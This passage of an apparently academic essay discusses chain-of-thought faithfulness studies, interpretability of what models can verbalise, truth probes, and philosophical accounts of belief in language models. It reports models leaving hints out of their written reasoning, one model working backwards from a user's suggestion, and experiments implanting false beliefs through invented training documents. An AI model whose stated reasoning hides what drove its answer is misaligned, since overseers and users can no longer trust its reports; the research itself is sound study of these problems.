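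Suppose 50 answers switch to the hinted option, and 15 of the chains acknowledge the hint. The faithfulness score is then 15/50, or 30 percent. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models this way, adjusting for answers that would have switched by chance. The score, averaged over six kinds of hint, was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

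The stocking shoppers would also score badly on this test, since the position of a pair affected their choices and they did not mention it. But the score measures only whether the chain of thought mentions one influence. A model could leave the professor out of its chain of thought and still rely on the calculation it wrote down, perhaps because the hint only made it check option C more carefully.

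*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, describes a test that needs no hint. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible chain of reasoning for each. In those cases, the model must have given at least one of its answers for a reason other than the one in its chain. They counted 13 percent of pairs as such cases for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

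These figures do not contradict the low scores on the hint test, because a model can answer both paired questions consistently and still leave out something that influenced it. The figures do suggest that reasoning models seldom make up an argument to justify an answer to a simple factual comparison.

### When the chain does the work

Researchers can also cut the chain of thought off halfway and make the model answer, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the text. For the bat-and-ball problem, they could change the total in the chain from $1.10 to $1.30. A model that relied on its chain would answer 15 cents, because 2x + 1 = 1.30 gives x = 0.15. An answer of 5 cents would be harder to interpret, since the model could have ignored the chain or read it and noticed the mistake.

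Lanham, Chen and colleagues used such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that models relied heavily on their chains for some tasks and almost ignored them for others. So a single score for a model can be misleading, because the same model may need its chain for a hard calculation but not for a question it can answer from memory.

Whether a model's chain of thought shows its use of a hint also depends on how hard the hint is to use. A model can follow a remark about a professor without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to do substantial work to use a hint, their chains almost always showed that work. DeepSeek-R1 guessed poorly at the competition question about number bases when it could not write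 its reasoning, which also suggests that the chain helps models solve hard problems.

Even then, for some steps, the chain records only the result. A model that writes "36 + 59 = 95" in the middle of a long calculation may depend on that line for everything that follows, but the line does not show how the model did the addition.

### What a model can put into words

More recently, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside several of Anthropic's Claude models for the difference between what the models can report and what they cannot (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares this difference to that between planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture.

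At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. For every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a direction of change in this list that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either next or later on. They calculated:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the internal state at an earlier layer, and h_final is the state at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h changes h_final. Averaging over a thousand texts picks out changes that tend to lead to a word in general, not just in one sentence. At any point, only a few of these word directions are strongly active, and the researchers call the states that can be built from a few of them the J-space.

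The researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active, and when they swapped in the direction for "rugby", the model named rugby. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside typically accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest.

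The word directions also affect reasoning that the model never writes down. Their effect on reports is less surprising, because the researchers chose them for their effect on words. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 facts that needed a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

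Other tasks did not depend on these directions. The table shows the results when the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, with a French sentence inserted, changes language | Yes | Yes |

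The model used information about the language in all four tasks, but the swap affected only the first two. A similar experiment concerned line length. When a model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among its active word directions. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

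The researchers then suppressed the ten most active word directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse on problems with hidden steps. Its performance on school-level maths problems fell considerably less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This is good evidence that the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, because the written steps apparently replaced results that it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

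### Whether this is a division between two kinds of thinking

The J-space resembles working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 processing. It has limited capacity, and models need it for flexible reasoning but not for many routine tasks. According to Dehaene and colleagues, about 25 word directions can be active at once, but they amount to perhaps six separate ideas, compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. They also report that models do moderately worse at arithmetic when asked to keep a concept in mind at the same time, much as people can under cognitive load.

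But the hidden step about the spider takes place in one pass through the network, before the model has written a word. It is flexible and draws on a limited store, yet it is as fast as the routine processing around it. Melnikoff and Bargh objected that two-system theorists bundle together features that can occur separately, and this step seems to be an example in a machine. The J-space's directions are patterns across the same units that do everything else, so it is not a separate system. The theory of the human brain that inspired the study, by contrast, expects some cells to be specialised for the job the J-space does.

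Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic for a model if it does not need the J-space. Anyone who adopts this definition would be arguing in a circle if they then claimed to have discovered that automatic tasks do not need the J-space. The experiments with the Spanish passage avoid this problem because the difference between naming a language and continuing to write in it was clear beforehand. For many other tasks, the researchers say they cannot predict whether a model will need the J-space.

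The method also misses ideas that have no single word in the model's vocabulary, and it does not show how the active ideas fit together. The model may therefore be able to report some ideas that the method places outside the J-space. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally, replicated some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic, so they are less likely to be unique to Claude.

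Reporting an idea is also different from explaining how one reached it. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. If it then wrote that it had added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7, we would have good reason to accept this as an account of its main steps, but much less reason to accept a claim about how it had added 4 and 17. The J-space contained the result, 21, but the model could have found it by combining an estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did to find 95.

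## Whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France

A belief is supposed to last, but an idea can be active inside a model for only one sentence. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel therefore asks how steady a model's answers are. He compares two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

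In 2023 he told GPT-4 that the capital of France was Nice. The model contradicted him and suggested places outside Paris for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. Under mild pressure, however, it changed every answer it gave about cobalt.

The contrast remained two years later. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got the question about manganese right and sometimes wrong, and once gave both a wrong and a right answer in the same reply. It first said that the element was iron, with atomic number 27. It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the element was cobalt. Schwitzgebel found the models of the time very stable on widely known facts such as the capital of France. Current models are much more capable, so repeating the comparison today would probably require a more obscure fact than the position of cobalt.

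### Reading truth from a model's internal state

To a representationalist, a steady answer is only evidence that the model has stored the right kind of representation. Researchers can look for one with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal state. A linear probe calculates:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h, the probe's only input, is the internal state after the model has processed a sentence. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones.

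Suppose a model's internal state had only two numbers, and the probe had w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5. If "Paris is the capital of France" produced the state (2, 1), the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p would be 0.88. If "Lyon is the capital of France" produced (−1, 1), the total would be −2.5 and p would be 0.08.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why it makes sense to look inside. We can find out what a person thinks by offering her a bet, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number in a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, at least roughly, to count as belief-like:

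- **Accuracy.** It should usually be right about settled matters that the model has had the chance to learn. Otherwise it would not help to explain why the model does well.
- **Coherence.** It should treat a claim and its negation as opposites, give the same result when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** It should take the same form whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
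- **Use.** The model should rely on it in producing its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that it detects what a model believes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their sentences contained no negations. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

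A later finding may explain this. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions in models' internal states that are related to truth. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, while the other also depends on whether the sentence contains a "not". In a simplified version, a true sentence scores +1 on the general direction and a false one scores −1. The second direction gives the same scores for affirmative sentences and the opposite scores for negated ones. A probe that added the two would sort affirmative sentences perfectly, giving them +2 or −2, but it would give every negated sentence 0.

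### A coherence check

Researchers can also train a probe without telling it which sentences are true. Collin Burns and colleagues did this by looking for a probe whose answers fit together. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the quantity that their method tries to make as small as possible:

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The probe assigns probability q to a claim and q′ to its negation. These should sum to one, and the first term measures how far their sum is from one. The second term penalises uncertainty, since a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be perfectly coherent but uninformative. The table applies the formula to four invented probes.

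| Probe | "Paris is the capital" | "Paris is not the capital" | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly incoherent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Ignores "not" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upside down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalizes a probe that ignores "not", but it gives a perfect score to one that labels every true statement false and every false one true. Coherence shows only that the probe gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so we need some known facts to tell which answer means "true". The penalty for indecision can also mislead, because 0.5 is the correct probability that a fair coin will land heads.

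We can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should still sum to one. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties other than truth are equally coherent. A probe that detected what most Westerners believe would also give a high score to "Paris is the capital of France" and a low score to its negation.

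### How current models do on the four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They probed both the models' main internal state and individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong sensitivity to truth in large models |
| Use | Pushing the internal state along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did |
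| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied material found a direction that stayed consistent across subjects |

The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, under which any state that performs the main functions of a belief is a belief.

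Evidence that a model uses the information inside it matters most to a representationalist. Millière and Buckner (2026) stress in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that decoding information from a model does not show that the model relies on it. An experiment with the board game Othello shows how researchers can test for reliance. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a sufficiently complex probe might have computed the position from traces of the earlier moves. The researchers therefore edited the model's internal state so that a square appeared to have changed, and the model's next moves changed to suit the edited board.

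In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use this and similar experiments to argue that language models represent the world. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that the internal states of Llama-2 models encode the locations of cities in an arrangement that closely matches a real map. So a model may have stored something about where Paris is, as well as sentences about it.

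None of this quite establishes the sentence-like representation that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want. A direction for truth could show that the model marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true without showing that the marked representation has a reusable part for Paris. Lindsey and colleagues provide some separate evidence for reusable parts. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered factual questions and found that it combined facts it had stored separately.

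### What the model is disposed to do

For a dispositionalist, the probes are at best indirect evidence of belief. Schwitzgebel argues that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude, and that we should not rule out machines as believers just because they work differently inside.

Schwitzgebel's own account makes it difficult to attribute beliefs to machines, however, because it includes conscious experiences among a believer's dispositions. For example, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France would feel surprised to read otherwise. If a model has no experiences, it is at best in between believing and not believing, however well it answers. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", a state like belief that doesn't require consciousness. A model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked,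 often relies on this when it is relevant to something else, and rarely denies it or claims not to know. The model should also draw the obvious conclusions from it, and keep all these dispositions until it meets evidence to the contrary.

The models of early 2025 seemed to meet these conditions for Paris but not for cobalt. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a sharp line between having a belief* and answering inconsistently, and suggests that an attribution only needs to be good enough for its purpose. A teacher could say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "knew" where cobalt was if she wanted to predict how often it would pass a multiple-choice question, but not if she planned to print its answers without checking them.

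He expects people to drop the asterisk in practice, especially when they talk about robots. Suppose a robot in a hospital has put some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. Like Maxi looking for his chocolate, the robot goes back to the drawer. It says the pills should be there and asks who moved them. It would be hard to describe this without saying the robot thought the pills were in the drawer.

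### Whether the model has goals

A belief about Paris does not lead to action by itself. Nadia's belief about the milk leads her to the fridge only because she wants some. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, interpretationists and representationalists both expect a believer to have stable dispositions to act, so good internal representations are not enough for belief. A model's words would have to be consistent enough that the best explanation for them is that the model is trying to achieve something. Goldstein and Levinstein think the way models play strategic games suggests real planning, but that the evidence does not settle the matter.

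Part of the difficulty was that chatbots did little except talk. This is less true of models that now act as agents, such as those that shopped for groceries in Halimeh and colleagues' experiment. If someone asks an agent for a hotel in the French capital and it searches in Paris, an observer can explain the search by saying that the agent thinks Paris is the capital and aims to carry out the request. An interpretationist should accept this explanation if it also lets us predict what the agent does when circumstances change. If the hotels in Paris were full, we would expect the agent to try the suburbs rather than Nice.

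Friedman and Duede think research on belief in models should start from behaviour of this kind, observed in many situations, and use probes as a supplement. One of their reasons is that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In the Othello model, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours", and a probe for truth could similarly be detecting what experts believe.

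They also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. In Murphy's example, a lawyer accepts that her client is innocent without believing it. She may reason coherently and effectively in court, and we discover what she really believes only by watching her elsewhere. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can depend on what is convenient. Training a probe on one set of sentences varies neither the evidence nor the stakes. Such a probe also wouldn't easily reveal fragmented beliefs, which come into play only in certain situations.

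We could apply this to Paris by varying the evidence and the stakes separately. A model that believes Paris is the capital should keep its answer when a user merely insists that the capital is Lyon, as GPT-4 did with Nice. It should change its answer if it finds reliable reports that the French government has moved. Its answer should not depend on whether someone needs it for a pub quiz or for the address of an embassy.

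Friedman and Duede are right that no probe could replace behavioural tests. But their argument does not show that behaviour should always come first, because behaviour can be ambiguous too. A model that accepts a claim for the sake of a task could act for a long time like one that believes it, and changing the model's internal state might distinguish the two sooner.

### Facts that researchers implant

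If a model can believe something, researchers should be able to give it a new belief and test how firmly the model holds it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims and the language model Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* One claim was that people should bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 180°C).

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The first was to state the claim in a persuasive prompt. The second was to edit the network directly to change what it associated with a subject. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim was true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

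Direct editing did poorly throughout. The other two methods produced models that applied most of the claims without a reminder. For example, the models used the higher temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and it affected their estimates of how much a bakery spends on equipment maintenance.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep a claim when challenged. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on the documents usually kept the claim, and some tried to persuade their opponent, while models that had only read it in a prompt often gave it up. The trained models held less consistently to claims that contradicted basic science, such as that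 gravity follows an inverse cube law (its strength actually falls with the square of the distance).

The prompted models behaved much like a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence only for the sake of the case. They used the claim while the task called for it and dropped it when asked what they really thought. Yet ordinary truth probes usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false, both in these models and in those trained on documents. Someone who relied on such a probe would attribute to the prompted model a belief that it would drop when questioned.

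A stricter test gave better results. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from true statements. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed the most plausible ones from the documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Catching a claim does not show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages. The probes also responded to features associated with hypothetical situations, so the model may have represented some claims partly as suppositions. That possibility is relevant to what Evans and Stanovich call decoupling, which means keeping suppositions apart from beliefs, but the surprise words are a more mundane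 explanation.

Plausibility also mattered to people in the Hopi experiments, who seemed to take implausible sentences as false from the start. The resemblance is loose, because those people read each sentence once and the models trained on thousands of documents. But the experiments suggest a way to measure how firmly a model holds that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers could try to implant the claim "Lyon is the capital of France", then check how many documents that took and whether the claim survived arguments against it.

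### Quick answers and considered ones

Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron and then, after listing the elements, cobalt, which raises the question of which answer was its belief. That question arises only when a model gives different answers with and without reasoning, which doesn't happen for Paris and may not happen very often. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, written reasoning changed whether the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer was correct on about 15 percent of exam questions.

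Reasoning had even less effect on implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on documents supporting six false claims, then prompted it to think critically for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps. They also told it to think for periods ranging from five seconds to a full working day, and forced it to use exact numbers of tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the false claims. In one case the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion, true or false, once its chain of thought had reached one.

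These results suggest that a long chain of thought is not an independent check on the first answer. But the researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself, and later reasoning models might make better use of a longer chain of thought.

#### The considered answer

An intellectualist about belief would say that the model believed the element was cobalt, because that was its final answer and it reached it by combining more of what it had stored. If it had gone on to write about the element's uses, it would presumably have described cobalt's.

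But reasoning does not always improve an answer. In Yang and colleagues' study, it turned some right answers into wrong ones, and Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's suggestion to steps that would support it. So even an answer reached by reasoning can reflect the user's hint more than what the model takes to be true.

People and models also differ in whether they remember their conclusions. After Lucy works out that the ball costs 5 cents, she will probably remember it tomorrow. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model starts every new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, unless the developer has added a way to save notes. Claude's conclusion about cobalt lasted only as long as the conversation. At most, the network was disposed to reach it again if it had room to write out the list. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could treat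 this like the belief that there are fewer than 127 planets, and say that the network had stored the atomic numbers and had to infer the rest.

#### The quick answer

For Paris, we could reasonably identify the model's belief with its first answer instead, because that answer comes from its training without help from anything it has written. This does not work for iron, because the same reply went on to place iron next to manganese. Like Omar if he laughs at his own "10 cents", the model had few of the dispositions that would go with believing its first answer.

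A single quick answer also depends partly on chance, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities. Suppose the model gave cobalt a 55 percent probability and iron 40 percent. It would say iron in about 40 conversations out of 100, even though cobalt was more probable. To learn what the network is disposed to say immediately, we would have to look at the probabilities or ask the question many times.

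#### Both, in different fragments

Someone who thinks that beliefs are fragmented could say that the model believes both answers. Slocum and colleagues found a model that fits this view well. It applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The claim it used depended on the situation, much as David Lewis used different beliefs about Nassau Street on different occasions.

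Fragmentation explains the reply about iron and cobalt less well, because Claude gave both answers to one question, a few lines apart. The explanation would be more convincing if Claude had always said iron in quizzes and always said cobalt in chemistry lessons. If the answers vary between attempts in the same situation, describing the model's beliefs as fragmented adds nothing to the observation that the model is unreliable.

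#### Neither

Schwitzgebel thinks it is probably wrong to say that the models of early 2025 had a belief*, let alone a belief, about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. This seems the best description of that case, given how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer.

It would be less apt for a model whose answers conflicted in a regular way. A model asked to name element 27 might say iron whenever it has to answer in a single word, say cobalt whenever it can write first, and always treat cobalt as element 27 in other tasks. Because the one-word answer is the exception, we would have good reason to say that the model believes the element is cobalt and makes a predictable mistake when limited to one word. If it treated iron as element 27 in other tasks instead, we would have better reason to say that it believes the element is iron.

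So to decide between the answers, we need to know which one the model uses when nobody is asking about manganese. Calling one Type 1 and the other Type 2 does not settle this. Schwitzgebel would use the same test to tell whether Ben, who forgot that the bridge was closed, believed the email he had read.

### Whether the model is only playing a part

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still deny that the model believes anything. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes three ways of thinking about statements such as "ChatGPT thinks that Paris is the capital".

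On the "mindless machines" view, it is both false and inappropriate to say that a language model believes Paris is the capital of France. A common argument for this view is that the model only predicts the next word. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models*, warns that chatbots can create an illusion of a thinking creature, and holds that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Millière and Buckner call one version of this argument the redescription fallacy. It treats what a network was trained to do as a full description of what it does, and overlooks the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but that this led to creatures that keep track of the truth, at least some of the time. Predicting text about France may likewise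 be easier for a network that keeps track of its capital. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and evidence from probes and behaviour is needed to tell whether they do.

On the "mere roleplay" view, saying that a chatbot thinks something is useful, as it is with a character in a novel, but not literally true. The model plays a helpful assistant who knows the capital of France, and it could also play someone who thinks the capital is Lyon. Models can play people who are mistaken. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Claude Sonnet 5 gave many tempting wrong answers to reflection problems when it had to answer as a particular person would.

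Shevlin has two objections to the roleplay view. First, users find it hard to keep treating a chatbot as fiction when its developers have designed it to seem human. This may be true, but it only concerns what users believe, and they could be wrong. Second, playing a role usually requires someone to play it. An actor who plays a man confused about French geography must know what the man would say, while keeping his own beliefs about France. If a model is playing a part, it apparently needs some beliefs of its own about the world and the character. A defender of the view could answer that the network produces characters without being an actor, just as a printing press can produce novels without being a novelist. But a model, unlike a press, adjusts the story when a reader asks a new question, and to do so consistently it has to draw on information about what is true in the story and outside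 it.

Slocum and colleagues' results make it easier to test the objection that a model is only playing a role. Models that had read a false claim in a prompt seemed to be playing along, since they gave it up when challenged to say what they thought, but models trained on documents containing the claim did not give it up. If a model keeps saying Paris whatever character it has just played, and relies on that answer when working out what a confused character would get wrong, then roleplay explains little of its behavior.

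### Answers that change with the prompt

A related objection is that a model has no settled dispositions, because a different prompt can make it say almost anything. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a talk about medical decisions by language models where an audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it is also unclear what people believe, or whether their beliefs are consistent, because their answers depend on how researchers ask.

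This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but it does not excuse every change. People who give different probabilities in two surveys seldom change their minds about the capital of their own country. Whether a change counts against the belief depends on why the answer changed. If the user has asked for a story in which Lyon is the capital, saying Lyon does not count against the belief, just as a person who hides her opinion out of politeness may still hold it. If the model switches to Lyon because the user sounds annoyed or has misspelt a word, the change does count against it.

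Shevlin's third framework treats models as "minimal cognitive agents" with limited states resembling beliefs and desires. He suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with several scales, so that we can give a model some credit without treating it as equivalent to a person. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar position, arguing that the way people ordinarily talk about language models gives us some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to them, as long as we understand these in undemanding terms and remain open to evidence against them. It urges much more caution about consciousness. Ordinary usage is rather weak evidence here because, as Shevlin says, companies have deliberately built chatbots that invite people to talk about them this way.

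The scales are more useful if we keep them separate. A model could give the same answer about Paris in every conversation and yet fail to use it when planning a journey. Another might plan the journey correctly but agree that the capital is Nice if a user kept insisting. Neither would fully believe that Paris is the capital, but a traveller who wanted help with a booking would have good reason to prefer the second.
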